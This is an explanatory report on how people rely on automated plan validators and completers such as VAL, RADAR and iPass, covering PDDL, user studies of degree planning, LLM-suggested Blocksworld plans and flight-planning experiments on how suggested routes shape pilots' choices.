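# Human reliance on automated plan validators and plan completion tools

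## How plan validators and plan completers work

A plan validator is a program that checks whether each step of a plan is possible when its turn comes and whether the plan achieves its goal. A plan completer proposes the steps missing from a plan that a person has begun. Both grew out of automated planning, a branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a machine can compute a course of action from a description of the world, and both have found uses outside the laboratory. *VAL* (Howey, Long and Fox, 2004) describes a validator that was first used to check plans in a planning competition and later helped prepare operations for the Mars lander Beagle 2. *RADAR* (Grover, Sengupta and colleagues, 2020) presents two tools built by a research group at Arizona State University: RADAR, a prototype for fire chiefs dispatching engines and ambulances, and iPass, for graduate students putting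 together a plan of study.

In all of these settings a person makes the final decision, so the outcome depends largely on how that person uses the tool's output. Some researchers expect a checker or completer to free the planner's attention for harder problems, while others expect ready-made suggestions to narrow the options the planner considers. More recently, some have argued that people should hand routine approvals to an automated reviewer, because AI agents ask their users to approve one action after another. Experiments can settle part of this disagreement by showing when a person working with such a tool catches more errors than either would alone. But the answer also depends on which errors the tool can catch, which depends on how it works.

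### States, actions and the language PDDL

Planning researchers still work with a formalism that goes back to STRIPS, a planning system of 1971. Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), write a planning problem as four sets, $P = \langle F, I, A, G \rangle$. $F$ holds the facts that can be true or false, $I$ the facts that are true at the start, $G$ the facts that must be true at the end, and $A$ the available actions. Each action $a$ carries three lists: its preconditions $Pre(a)$, the facts it makes true, $Add(a)$, and the facts it makes false, $Del(a)$. A state $s$ is simply the set of facts that are true at a given moment. Action $a$ can run in $s$ only if $Pre(a) \subseteq s$, and it then produces the state

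$$s' = (s \setminus Del(a)) \cup Add(a).$$

The order of deleting and adding facts matters only when an action lists the same fact as both deleted and added. VAL deletes first, so the fact ends up true, whereas Ramírez and Geffner write the addition first, which would leave it false. A plan is an ordered set of actions meant to lead from the starting state to the goal. It solves the problem if every action's preconditions hold when that action is applied and every fact in $G$ is true in the final state.

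A machine needs these sets in writing. Most planning researchers use PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott released in 1998. Fox and Long extended the language with numbers and time for the 2002 International Planning Competition. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) explains an early design decision to describe the actions in one file, the domain, and to list the objects, the starting facts and the goal in another, the problem. The same domain can be used with any number of problems. For a university, the rules of the degree go into the domain and each student's record goes into a separate problem. The machine's description of what each action requires and changes is called its domain model.

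The problem file must list every fact that holds at the start. Whatever it leaves out counts as false, so if a clerk forgets to enter a course, the validator treats it as one the student never took.

### Checking a degree plan

In iPass, a student's plan has to satisfy a set of rules: thirty credits at three credits a course, three courses in the chosen specialization, two research courses, a committee of three whose chair works in that specialization, and a defence in the last semester. Students who arrive without certain undergraduate prerequisites must make them up before taking any normal course, and the make-up courses earn nothing towards the thirty credits. Four actions are enough to show how a check runs on rules like these. (The encoding is a simplified one, and Professor Lee is invented.)

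| Action | Requires | Adds | Deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Computer Organization | Computer Organization outstanding | Computer Organization done | Computer Organization outstanding |
| Choose the AI specialization | no specialization yet | AI specialization | no specialization yet |
| Take Artificial Intelligence | Computer Organization done | Artificial Intelligence done | nothing |
| Appoint Lee as chair | AI specialization; Lee works in AI | chair appointed | nothing |

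At the start, the student still has to take Computer Organization and has not chosen a specialization, and Lee works in AI. The goal is to complete Artificial Intelligence and appoint a chair. Suppose the student drafts three steps: choose the AI specialization, take Artificial Intelligence, and appoint Lee as chair.

The validator begins with the starting state and looks up what the first step requires. "No specialization yet" is true, so the step can run, and the new state is {Computer Organization outstanding, AI specialization, Lee works in AI}. The next step, Artificial Intelligence, requires "Computer Organization done", which is not in the state. The validator stops and reports the required facts that are missing, in this case only "Computer Organization done". Grover and colleagues show this case in iPass: a student who places Artificial Intelligence at the start of the first semester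 and presses the validation button gets a message that Computer Organization must come first. If the student inserts the missing course, all four steps run and the final state contains both goal facts.

Other rules work the same way. In *iPass*, the shorter paper on the degree planner, Grover, Sengupta and colleagues give the example of a student who picks a committee chair from outside the specialization, an error that VAL also catches.

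In its simplest setting, VAL reports only that a plan has failed. A verbose setting names the failing actions, but Howey and colleagues found this of limited use, because a long precondition can fail on one small item. In their example, a factory machine's complicated start-up condition fails only because nobody has switched the machine on. So they added repair advice, which VAL derives from the logical form of the unmet condition. If a single fact is missing, VAL advises making it true. If several facts must hold together, it lists all the missing ones, and if any one of several would do, it lists the alternatives. VAL generally doesn't recommend a specific action unless the repair is obvious, for instance when only one action could bring about the missing fact. If several actions could, the human planner chooses between them.

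VAL is still used two decades later, largely to check plans that language models write. *Localizing and Correcting Errors for LLM-based Planners* (2026) calls it the standard tool for this and uses its yes-or-no verdict and the first action whose preconditions fail. *SCOPE* (2026) gets somewhat more from a similar validator: the position of the failing action, the missing facts, and the goals still unmet. A report that ends at the first failing action can leave a human reader unaware of later faults. If the student's draft also named a chair from the wrong department, the student would not find out until they had repaired the course order and run the check again.

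Real plans also involve time and quantities. An action may have a condition that must hold for its whole duration, such as a spacecraft battery staying above a critical charge. Howey and colleagues give the example of a condition that requires $t^4 - 3t + 1 > 0$ for every $t$ between 0 and 3. The expression equals 1 at $t = 0$ and 73 at $t = 3$, but it is about $-0.44$ at $t = 0.5$, so a validator that tested only the end points would pass a plan that fails early on. VAL has to look for the points where such expressions cross zero. On the Beagle 2 power model, it could identify the period when activities drew more power than the sun supplied and the charge fell too low.

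### Completing a plan that a person has begun

Completion needs a planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions from start to goal. An ordinary planner would search from scratch and might throw away everything the student had chosen. RADAR and iPass avoid this by rewriting the problem so that the student's choices become part of the goal.

The method comes from work with a different purpose. Ramírez and Geffner wanted to infer which goal a person was pursuing from a few observed actions, and for that they needed plans that contained the observed actions in the observed order. Their compilation, as planning researchers call such a rewriting, adds one new fact $p_a$ for every observed action $a$. The new fact is a marker. The first observed action gets the extra effect of making its own marker true. Every later observed action $a$ gets a conditional effect, $p_b \rightarrow p_a$,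 where $b$ is the observed action just before it: $a$ makes its marker true only if the marker of $b$ is true already. Finally the last marker joins the goal. (If the same action occurs twice among the observations, the second occurrence gets a new name.)

A student has chosen the AI specialization and then the Artificial Intelligence course, and wants the rest of the plan filled in. In the rewritten problem, choosing the specialization also sets marker 1, and taking the course sets marker 2 if marker 1 is true. The goal is now to complete Artificial Intelligence, appoint a chair and make marker 2 true. Only the course can set marker 2, and only after the student has chosen the specialization, so any plan that reaches this goal must contain both choices in the right order. Ramírez and Geffner state the general result that the solutions of the rewritten problem are exactly the plans for the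 original goal that contain the observed actions in order. An existing planner can therefore complete the plan without modification. In the example, it must add Computer Organization before Artificial Intelligence and Lee's appointment after the choice of specialization.

Completing the plan also repaired it, since the two choices alone would have failed validation. RADAR uses the compilation for both completion and repair. iPass shows the student's entries in black and the planner's additions in green, and it notifies the student if no valid plan can contain their choices.

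The compilation fixes the order of the person's steps but not their positions. *ProtoReasoning* (2025), which trains language models on planning tasks, uses a stricter definition of completion. It counts a completed plan as correct only if the plan passes VAL and keeps every given action in its exact position. Under that rule, no completion of a plan with Artificial Intelligence in first place could be correct.

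The student receives one of many possible plans. Even in the four-action example, five orderings satisfy every requirement, and with a second eligible professor there would be ten plans, all of the same length. A planner that minimizes total action cost counts each action as 1 unless the model specifies otherwise, so these plans tie and some detail of the search determines which one is returned. Grover and colleagues acknowledge that a student might prefer some completions to others, but iPass does not take this into account.

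### What "valid" can mean

In everyday speech, calling a plan "valid" can mean at least four different things: each step can be executed, the plan reaches its goal, the person who will live with the plan considers it good, or the plan will work in the world. People often assume the last meaning, which requires the model to match the world.

Planning researchers use "valid" inconsistently, even for formal properties. *Scaling LLM Planning* (2025) calls a plan sound if someone could execute it, valid if it also reaches the goal, and optimal if it does so at the lowest cost. iPass has one button for "validation", which tests whether every step can run and explains any failure, and another for "checking", which tests whether the plan meets all the graduation requirements and returns only yes or no. A plan containing only Computer Organization passes validation, so a student who pressed only that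 button would not learn whether the plan leads to a degree.

A formal check covers only the preferences that somebody has written down. In PDDL2.1, a problem file can include a metric for comparing plans, such as total fuel, and Fox and Long note that people almost never judge real plans by the number of actions alone. But a metric can refer only to the plan's total time and to quantities that the domain model tracks. In their delivery example, the model records fuel but not distance, so nobody can ask for the shortest route without first changing the model. Howey and colleagues list goals that no planning language can express, including political, ambiguous and secret ones. A student who hopes to work with a particular supervisor, or dreads a particular exam, has preferences of roughly this sort.

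The weakest part of these tools is the match between their model and the world. In *Proactive Decision Support using Automated Planning*, an early description of RADAR, Vadlamudi, Chakraborti and colleagues (2016) accept that a complete model of the world is very hard to provide and conclude that nobody should rely completely on a plan the system generates. The rules in their own degree planner, iPass, differ significantly from the university's real ones, according to Grover and colleagues, who wrote them, so a plan could pass every test in iPass and still be rejected by the registrar's office.

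The problem file can be wrong even when the domain is right. In *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation*, Rosa, Santos and colleagues (2026) had a language model turn plain descriptions of tasks into PDDL problem files. They accepted a file only if it parsed, fitted the given domain, led to a plan that VAL passed, and passed a second language-model call that compared it with the description. Acceptance by these tests still diverged substantially from agreement with reference files that people had curated. Some of the gap may be harmless, since one of their comparisons looks for a structural match and two different encodings can describe the same task. But if a file wrongly records that a student has taken Computer Organization, the validator will accept a plan that puts Artificial Intelligence in the first semester, because the plan is valid for the file it was given.

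A sound validator, one that never accepts a plan that breaks the formal rules, therefore guarantees that the steps are executable and reach the goal, but only relative to its model. It does not guarantee that the plan will satisfy anyone's preferences or work in the world. Abdulaziz and Lammich (2018), in *A Formally Verified Validator for Classical Planning Problems and Solutions*, wrote a validator inside a theorem prover and proved that it accepts a plan if and only if the problem is well formed and the plan valid under an explicit definition of both. They compared it with VAL and found that VAL could confuse two different facts, such as $P$ applied to the objects "OA" and "OB" and $P$ applied to "O" and "AOB", which spell the same string when run together. They used this flaw to build incorrect plans that VAL accepted. VAL also rejected some correct plans and crashed on 111 competition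 problems. The incorrect acceptances never showed up on the competition's own benchmarks, so ordinary testing had missed them. For a degree planner, this is probably a smaller concern than an outdated rule in the domain file, but VAL's acceptance does not quite guarantee that a plan is valid in the model. A learned checker, meaning one built from a trained model such as a language model, comes with no proof of this kind.

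In this report, coverage means the share of important errors that a checker can detect. A validator can check prerequisites perfectly and still have low coverage if most errors in degree plans come from courses that clash or are not offered.

### Trust, reliance and two kinds of error

Trust is a person's attitude towards the tool, or their stated belief that it is right. A student who tells an interviewer that iPass knows the degree rules is expressing trust. Reliance is what the person does with the output, whether they accept, edit, reject or check it. A student who submits a plan as soon as it passes is relying on the validator. Trust and reliance often go together, but a student who doubts the tool may still submit the plan if the deadline is ten minutes away.

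Over-reliance means accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, as when a student submits a plan that the tool approved but that breaks a rule the university introduced last month. Calibrated trust is high when the tool is right and low when it is wrong. A student with calibrated trust in iPass would rely on it for course order but check the current regulations personally.

Grover and colleagues, citing research by Parasuraman and Manzey, warn designers that automation can lead to errors of omission and commission. An omission error is a problem that a person misses because the tool did not flag it. Suppose Professor Lee will be on leave in the year of the defence. The model has no information about leave, so the validator passes the plan, and the student does not write to Lee to ask, as they would have done without the tool. A commission error is following a wrong recommendation. For example,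 the completer might put an elective in the spring semester when the department teaches it only in autumn, and the student accepts the suggestion even though the timetable is open in another window.

Omission errors are hard to measure because, by definition, the validator's lack of a warning must have caused the person to miss the problem. People also miss problems without any tool, so an experimenter can show this cause only by comparing the validator's users with people who checked the same plan unaided.

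Validators mainly lead to omission errors because of the form of their output. A validator proposes no steps, so users have little to follow wrongly. It returns a list of violations, which is empty both when the plan has no faults and when its only faults lie outside the validator's model. The user sees this result when deciding whether to keep looking for faults. The better the validator performs on the errors it covers, the more natural it becomes to read a pass as a verdict on the whole plan.

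A completer fills the gaps in a plan with specific courses and names. The person can accept each of these recommendations with no further work, so the completer's mistakes enter the plan as commission errors. The planner has already ruled out every completion that breaks the domain model's rules, so the remaining mistakes are choices that the person would not have wanted or that the real world does not allow. Running the validator on the finished plan does not help much. In iPass, both functions use the same domain model, so if the model does not specify which courses run in spring, the completer can schedule an autumn course then and the validator will pass it.

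The pairing has exceptions. A completed plan that looks finished can discourage a person from looking for what is missing, which can lead to an error of omission. A validator with outdated rules can flag an acceptable course in a student's plan, and a student who then drops the course has made an error of commission. The harm from such a false alarm depends on whether the person can overrule it. Vadlamudi and colleagues asked seven people who had tried RADAR whether an alert should stop a plan from going out or only warn, and four wanted it to stop the plan.

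## The case for checking and completion as aids to a human planner

The Arizona State researchers who built RADAR and iPass want a planning program to assist a human planner who keeps control of the plan. In older systems such as MAPGEN, which planned activities for the Mars rovers, the program did the planning and people advised it. Grover and colleagues reverse these roles in RADAR, where a fire commander builds the plan and the program flags problems and, when asked, repairs or extends the plan.

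The commander keeps control partly because they have to answer for the result and partly because the program's model has gaps. Vadlamudi and colleagues warn that a plan built on such a model could do damage as well as miss its goal. People, however, lose track of a plan with many resources and little time. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a later book from the same group, describes RADAR's intended users as experts who know the domain in detail but may still be unable to compute a plan. Watching for errors is also tiring, and Grover and colleagues present RADAR as relief from some of that work. If they are right, a commander who no longer has to count engines has more attention left for judgments that the program can't make.

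Grover and colleagues rate RADAR's autonomy on Sheridan and Verplank's ten-point scale, where a higher number means more autonomy for the machine. They put it at 7 for gathering information, 3 or 4 for choosing actions, and 1 for carrying them out. They keep the last two numbers low because they accept, citing Wickens and colleagues, that more automation can improve routine performance but leave people much worse at responding when it fails. They therefore recognize that ready-made plans carry a risk, and they hope to contain it by limiting RADAR to advice.

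Much of RADAR's advice comes from landmarks, which are facts that every successful plan must make true at some point. (In the four-action degree plan, "Computer Organization done" is one.) When the commander picks a goal, RADAR computes the landmarks and compares them with the available resources. In a scenario from Vadlamudi and colleagues, a small fire breaks out in a building, and RADAR alerts the commander that the plan will need either big or small engines. The commander tries to send big ones, but there are not enough, and RADAR blocks the step until the commander has requested more. In the later version of RADAR, a "Fix" button adds the missing steps to a broken plan, and the commander can undo any fix. A "Suggest" button proposes how to finish the plan.

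The commander can also reject rules in RADAR's model. In an example from Grover and colleagues, RADAR's plan notifies the station's fire chief before sending out big engines and rescuers. A commander who sees no need for this asks for an explanation, and RADAR lists the rules on which its model and the commander's differ. The commander accepts the rule about rescuers, rejects the rule about big engines, and gets a new plan based on the revised model. This is sensible if the commander is right, but if the commander is wrong, RADAR will now pass plans that break a real rule.

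The direct evidence for RADAR is thin and comes from the survey of seven people by Vadlamudi and colleagues. All seven found the alerts relevant, six felt in control of the planning, and six preferred an early alert to replanning after a failure. Average satisfaction was 7.14 out of 10. The survey had no comparison group, so it measured first impressions of the tool rather than its effect on plans. A proper experiment would have needed fire commanders who had time to take part. Grover and colleagues considered training novices instead, but thought this would be expensive and the results would still poorly reflect how experts behave. They switched to a kind of planning that graduate students at their university already had to do.

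### The iPass experiment

Fifty-nine students took part in the iPass experiment, but software errors spoiled three sessions, leaving 56 participants, six of them undergraduates. Each came to the laboratory for an hour, received $15, and read one document about the degree rules and another about the interface. Each then had 20 minutes per plan to build degree plans for two invented students, whose records the software had generated at random. Grover and colleagues told participants in advance that they would have to explain their plans, hoping this would make them take the task seriously.

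The researchers assigned the students to four groups of 13 to 15. All four had the yes-or-no "Check" button, but they differed in what else they had. iPass did not accept plans that failed this check.

| Group | Tools besides the yes-or-no check | Students happy with their final plan | Explanations opened, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | none | the fewest | not available |
| Validation | messages naming the error | six | not available |
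| Suggestion | completion of the plan, explanations | half | 0.14 |
| Both | all of these | half | 0.91 |

Students with both aids finished faster than students with none. If the aids had no effect, a gap at least this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time for the first plan (p < 0.05) and less than 1% of the time for the second (p < 0.01). No other difference in times between groups was significant, including those between one aid and none and between both aids and one. Grover and colleagues conclude that students needed the full set of tools to plan faster. The data are too weak to support this, because an experiment with about 14 people in each group could easily miss a moderate benefit from validation alone.

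The measured times are also flawed, because they include the time students spent on feedback. Unaided students wrote significantly more than students with both aids when the form asked which other features they wanted, so some of the difference might be time spent writing these answers. But the measured difference may also be too small. Grover and colleagues report that many unaided students never arrived at a valid plan, though they don't give the number. If the clock stopped for these students after 20 minutes, the aids helped more than the measured times show.

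Grover and colleagues expected every group to make its second plan faster because of practice. The two groups with validation sped up most and the unaided group least, although the result was statistically significant only for the group with both aids (p < 0.01), not for the group with validation alone (p < 0.1). Their explanation is that the error messages taught students the rules. A student who has read that Computer Organization must come before Artificial Intelligence can apply this to the next plan. If so, this is a good argument for validators, because a person can accept a completed plan without learning why its steps are there. But the students kept their tools for the second plan, so the experiment doesn't show whether they had learned the rules or had just become quicker at using the tools.

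Students who had the "Suggest" button clicked it about four times per plan, then deleted many of the suggested steps and added others. Grover and colleagues infer that the suggestions missed preferences the planner had not been given. Some of the deletions may just reflect how the tool works, since one click fills in the whole plan and a student who wants a different completion has to remove something first. Either way, the students did not simply accept the suggestions. Despite the extra editing, they were about as satisfied as the validation group. Half of them were happy with the final plan, compared with six students in the validation group, a difference of about one person.

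Later that year the group published *RADAR-X* (Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2020), a version of RADAR designed to infer what the user wants. A commander who dislikes a plan can enter an alternative, such as sending small and big engines together, and ask why the program did not choose it. The program shows the rule that makes the alternative impossible. It can then treat the alternative as a sign of the commander's preferences and look for the valid plan that keeps as much of it as possible. It does not flag an alternative merely because it costs more, since the commander may have reasons that are not in the program's model.

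iPass had explanations as well, but students hardly opened them. The averages of 0.14 and 0.91 come to roughly two openings in the whole suggestion group and about a dozen in the group with both aids. The explanations listed the degree rules that supported the suggested steps, on the assumption that the student knew none of them. Students who had just read a document with the same rules may have had little use for that. It is also possible that they saw no reason to question a plan that they could submit as it was. The two possibilities have very different implications for trust, and counting clicks can't separate them.

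Participants wrote that they preferred validation to suggestion because it pointed to a specific error when they were stuck. The preference was not statistically significant, but other findings fit with it. The unaided students pressed "Check" most often, as one would expect if they knew their plan was wrong but not why. Eleven of them asked for more feedback; five of the eleven described something like validation, and three wanted course suggestions. Validation alone also significantly reduced how much students wrote about missing features, which led Grover and colleagues to ask what suggestions and explanations had added.

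The comments of the students who had both aids offer a possible answer. These students wrote more about personal preferences, and Grover and colleagues think they began to care about the quality of a plan once making a valid one was no longer hard. This is the experiment's best support for the idea that such tools free a planner's attention for harder questions. It would be stronger if someone had rated the plans and found them better.

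The researchers also expected the aids to help inexperienced students most. Only 18 of the 56 students had filed a real plan of study before, so most of the "experts" in this experiment had never done the task. Previous experience did not significantly affect how long students took. Experienced students were slightly faster in three of the groups, and inexperienced students were faster in the group with only suggestions. Grover and colleagues suspect that students who arrived with ideas about the rules built plans that looked valid to them but were not valid in iPass, and then had to correct them repeatedly after pressing "Validate". But the group with only suggestions had no such button, and experienced students were slightly faster in the group with only validation. With four or five experienced students per group, these differences may be due to chance. Inexperienced students were more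 likely to call the task simple if they had both aids than if they had none.

### What the experiment could not reveal

The RADAR-X paper by Valmeekam and colleagues cites the iPass experiment as evidence that decision support helps people make "faster and better decisions". "Faster" is fair for both aids together, but "better" is harder to defend because iPass evaluated every plan by the same rules its aids used, so the validator could never approve a step that the final check would reject. The validator could still pass an unfinished plan, but the final check caught this before the student could submit.

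The experiment could not reveal over-reliance, because the tools' output was never wrong by the standard that counted. A student who believed every message without looking at the rules document would have done just as well as one who checked each message against it, and would have finished sooner. The required check also guaranteed that no submitted plan had errors that iPass could detect, and nobody looked for other kinds.

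Commission errors were quite possible because iPass's rules differed from the university's. An experienced student might have drafted a plan that the registrar would have approved, then changed it because iPass rejected it. That change was correct within the experiment but might have been a commission error at the registrar's office.

A fairer test of reliance would need a tool that is sometimes wrong, like the one researchers gave airline flight planners in the 1990s. The iPass experiment would need only a small change. The experimenters could keep a rule in the students' document, remove it from the validator and the final check, and score the plans by the full document. If students with validation broke the removed rule more often than students without it, the lack of a warning from the validator would have caused omission errors. If they broke it less often, the group would have some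 hard evidence for its hope that validation frees attention.

The experiment offers some evidence about reliance, because students edited the completer's suggestions heavily rather than accepting them passively. But deleting a valid course because a student would rather take another is a different skill from noticing that a course is not offered, and someone can be good at the first and careless about the second. The experiment offers even less evidence about trust. The feedback questions that Grover and colleagues report covered whether the task was simple, whether the feedback helped and whether the student liked the final plan. A student could agree with all three and still doubt that iPass had the rules right.

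The results also can't show that a person and the tool together catch more errors than either alone. Many unaided students failed to produce a valid plan, so people seem to have needed help. But the completer could have produced a plan that satisfied all of iPass's rules without any student. If the students contributed anything, it was knowledge of what a person would want from a degree, and the only measure of that was whether they said they were happy with the plan.

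### Puzzles with suggestions from a language model

The completer in iPass could suggest only plans that satisfied its rules. Language models don't guarantee this, but they can suggest plans for problems that nobody has written down formally. Some of the same researchers later tested what happens when people get suggestions that are often wrong. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) argued that a model could be a good source of ideas for a human planner even if it was very bad at producing correct plans. This makes sense if the human can tell which ideas are bad.

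The puzzles came from Blocksworld, an old test problem in planning research. A few coloured blocks stand on a table or on each other, and the solver has to rearrange them into a given stack. The solver may move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of it. The puzzles had three to five blocks, and most needed eight moves or fewer. In a preliminary study, 39 of 50 people solved the one they received.

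In the first experiment with suggestions, 17 of 23 people solved their puzzle unaided, and 18 of 22 solved it when shown a plan from Instruct-GPT3, a model that could solve only about 7% of such puzzles. Valmeekam and colleagues describe this as a modest improvement. About 16 of the 22 would have succeeded at the unaided rate, so the improvement amounts to about two people. The groups did not differ significantly in success rate, time or mental workload. Four of the 22 judged the suggested plan correct, and two of these four submitted it. At the model's success rate, only one or two of the 22 suggestions were likely to be correct, so some of the four probably misjudged theirs.

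Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and larger groups in a second paper of the same name and year. They found no significant difference in accuracy (p = 0.22), time (p = 0.92) or workload (p = 0.52) between 49 people without suggestions and 48 with them. Three of the 48 accepted a wrong suggestion, and two of those three submitted it as their plan.

Three of the 48 participants, about 6%, accepted a wrong suggestion, but not all 48 were shown one. GPT-4 solved about 34% of these puzzles, so if the participants saw a typical selection of its plans, around 32 of them had a wrong one, and the three who accepted it were about 9% of that group. This is still low, and Valmeekam and colleagues say only that it shows a potential for automation bias, the tendency to go along with a machine's output. Calibrated trust also requires accepting correct suggestions, which this figure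 doesn't measure. Participants who rejected every suggestion would have avoided the wrong ones but also lost the third that were correct.

The task makes the low rate easy to understand. Everything a person needed to check the plan was on the screen, and the researchers recommended using pen and paper. A wrong plan either included an impossible move or ended with the wrong stack, and anyone who drew the blocks and followed the moves would see the error. Most people could also solve the puzzle alone, so they lost little by rejecting the suggestion. An error is harder to spot in a degree plan that includes a course the department has stopped teaching, because the plan looks normal and the student would have to think of checking the timetable.

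The instructions also encouraged checking, with a warning that the AI agent was "not perfect and can make mistakes". Participants started with a 50-cent bonus, gained a dollar for a correct plan and lost the 50 cents for a wrong one. Those who received suggestions also had to state whether the suggestion was correct, which few tools require. Each person had only one test puzzle, so nobody could grow used to a tool that was nearly always right. These conditions are close to the best one could design for catching a wrong suggestion, and the study gives little reason to expect the same care from someone who has accepted a hundred good suggestions in a row.

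The participants had no validator, but GPT-4 did in another part of the study. Valmeekam and colleagues took 50 Blocksworld puzzles that the model had failed, ran its plans through VAL, and returned the errors to the model for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 then solved 41 of the 50, taking an average of 3.68 rounds on those. It also solved 35 of 50 problems about transporting packages. But when the researchers replaced Blocksworld's terms with misleading ones, such as "attack" for "pick up", it solved only 5. Specific error messages helped little unless the planner had some grasp of the domain. The way a language model corrects itself is weak evidence about people, but the iPass students also valued messages that named the error.

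Both models are now outdated. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025, since updated) tested newer models on 360 new planning problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. GPT-3.5 solved none of them, GPT-5 solved 205 and Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, while the best conventional planner in the comparison solved 234. *SafeGen-LLM* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 solved all 48 Blocksworld problems in a set chosen to be hard. Two conventional planners solved 22 and 13 of them within a five-minute limit.

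Repeating the 2023 experiments with a current model would probably produce very few wrong suggestions for anyone to accept, at least on puzzles with five blocks. Failures now occur on larger problems. The Blocksworld problems of Corrêa and colleagues have up to 477 blocks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed 11 of the 45. Solutions to problems of this size can have more than a thousand moves, which nobody will check by hand. Corrêa and colleagues used VAL to check them.

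## The case that a suggested plan narrows a person's own search

Unlike someone solving a Blocksworld puzzle, a pilot flying around thunderstorms has to plan with incomplete information. A route that looks clear in the forecast may not be clear when the aircraft arrives. Philip Smith, Charles Layton and Elaine McCoy used this task in their experiments on planning aids in the early 1990s, and the results left them worried about how a ready-made plan affects the person who receives it.

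Critics of suggested plans and the builders of RADAR agree that the model inside a planning aid is likely to leave something out. An aid can therefore work well in the situations its designers foresaw and fail badly in others, which researchers call brittleness. Designers usually guard against this by leaving the final decision to a person, who should notice when the aid has gone wrong. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, call this person the typical "safety valve" and present evidence that the design of the aid can weaken this protection. If the computer shows a plan before the person has thought the problem through, that plan can influence how they see the situation and judge the alternatives. The person may then be least able to help when the aid fails, which is when they are needed. On this view, the "Suggest" button in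 iPass is riskier than its error messages.

### Three versions of a flight planner

Aircraft often have to change route in flight because of weather, traffic or a mechanical fault. In *Graphical Interfaces for Cooperative Planning Systems*, Smith, Layton and McCoy asked whether a computer should then recommend a whole flight plan or answer the pilot's "what if" questions. After analysing how five airline crews worked in a simulator, they built the Flight Planning Testbed, a program for studying this question.

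The testbed ran on a Macintosh with two colour screens. The first showed a map of the United States with the aircraft, its possible routes, the current weather and a forecast for one hour ahead. The second showed the legs of a route with the expected turbulence on each, and a comparison of up to four routes by arrival time, remaining fuel and distance. Airliners mostly follow fixed airways between navigational points, so planning a new route largely means choosing which points to pass through.

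The researchers made three versions, which differed in how much of this choice the computer took on.

| Version | What the computer did | When a computed route appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Sketching | worked out altitudes, fuel and arrival times for routes that the pilot drew point by point | never |
| Constraints | did the same, and also searched for the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and precipitation | when the pilot asked for one |
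| Automatic | did all of this, and also proposed a route with no forecast turbulence or precipitation | as soon as the problem opened |

All three versions gave access to the same weather, and pilots could draw their own routes in each.

In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested the versions on 30 pilots from eight major airlines, who averaged 9,300 flight hours as commercial pilots. Ten pilots, assigned at random, used each version. Training took about half of the three-hour session. Each pilot then worked through the same four flights in the same order, thinking aloud. Pilots using the automatic version were told they could accept the computer's route, keep the original or develop their own.

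Layton, McCoy and colleagues ran an identical experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, who share flight planning with the crew (*Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, 1993). The 1997 paper's conclusion that an early suggestion can significantly affect people's decisions draws on results from both the pilots and the dispatchers.

### The flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio

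The researchers designed the third flight to expose the computer's main weakness, which was that it treated forecasts as fact. Thunderstorms covered a wide area between Cheyenne and San Antonio. Some reached 43,000 feet, and the aircraft could climb only to 33,000, so the pilot had to go around them to the east or west.

The eastern route ran between two severe storms that could grow and merge, and it passed extremely close to the forecast position of an intense storm. Layton and colleagues considered it a poor choice. The western route was more reasonable, although the forecast showed moderate turbulence at some altitudes on the last third of the flight. The automatic version proposed the eastern route because it would avoid all turbulence and precipitation if the forecast was exactly right. The constraints version also proposed the eastern route to pilots who asked for no turbulence and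 no precipitation, but it proposed the western route to those who would accept light amounts of both.

*An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, Smith, McCoy and colleagues' NASA report on the pilots, gives the choices and the number of pilots who worked out more than one general kind of route, such as one east and one west of the storms.

| Version | Chose the poor eastern route | Explored more than one kind of route |
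|---|---|---|
| Sketching | 1 of 10 (10%) | 5 of 10 |
| Constraints | 3 of 10 (30%) | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic | 4 of 10 (40%) | 9 of 10 |

Smith and colleagues write that one of the designs "caused four times as many pilots to accept a poor flight amendment", but this compares four pilots with one, in groups of ten. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this wide would still arise about 30% of the time, by Fisher's exact test. The researchers report no significance test for this comparison. They do report one for the difference in exploration (p < 0.022), where the pilots who received a suggestion explored the most.

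That result is a little less surprising than it looks, because the count seems to include the computer's own route. On an earlier flight, pilots who accepted the suggestion and drew nothing else still counted as having explored one route. A pilot with the automatic version therefore began the San Antonio flight with an eastern route already counted and needed only a western one to have explored both, while a pilot with the sketching version had to draw two. Even so, nine of the ten pilots with the automatic version came up with an alternative to the suggestion, so at least three of the four who accepted the poor route must have looked at another kind first.

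One of the four compared the suggestion with the original route before looking at any weather. He then sketched a western route, saw that it crossed an area of moderate turbulence, rejected it and took the computer's route. In the debriefing he said he would prefer the western one.

The only pilot with the sketching version who chose the eastern route made much the same mistake without any help. He picked one navigational point at a time, steering away from whichever storm was nearest, and never compared east and west as whole routes. He also said afterwards that the western route was clearly better. Both men knew enough to choose well but did not use that knowledge when choosing.

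### How a suggestion could steer a pilot

A pilot who receives a plan may stop looking for others. This happened on the first flight, from Portland to Northbrook, where a line of thunderstorms blocked the way. Four of the ten pilots with the sketching version tried routes on both sides of the storms, and none of the other twenty did (p < 0.01). The gap was smaller and not significant on the second flight, and it reversed on the third. On the fourth, from Albuquerque to New Orleans, nine pilots with the automatic version explored more than one kind of route, compared with six with sketching and five with constraints. So a suggestion doesn't reliably make a person consider fewer alternatives. Perhaps pilots stopped early when the suggestion looked good and kept going when the flight looked difficult. Stopping early was harmless on the first flight, where all thirty pilots ended up going north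 of the storms, the more direct route.

The suggestion may also change how a pilot reads the evidence. The Northbrook flight illustrates this best. On the northern route, the pilot could either turn early towards the destination, passing close to the forecast storms, or stay further north for longer. The computer's route turned early. Nine of ten pilots in the constraints group and nine of ten in the automatic group chose the computer's route, compared with two of ten in the sketching group, where six took a more cautious northern route (p < 0.004).

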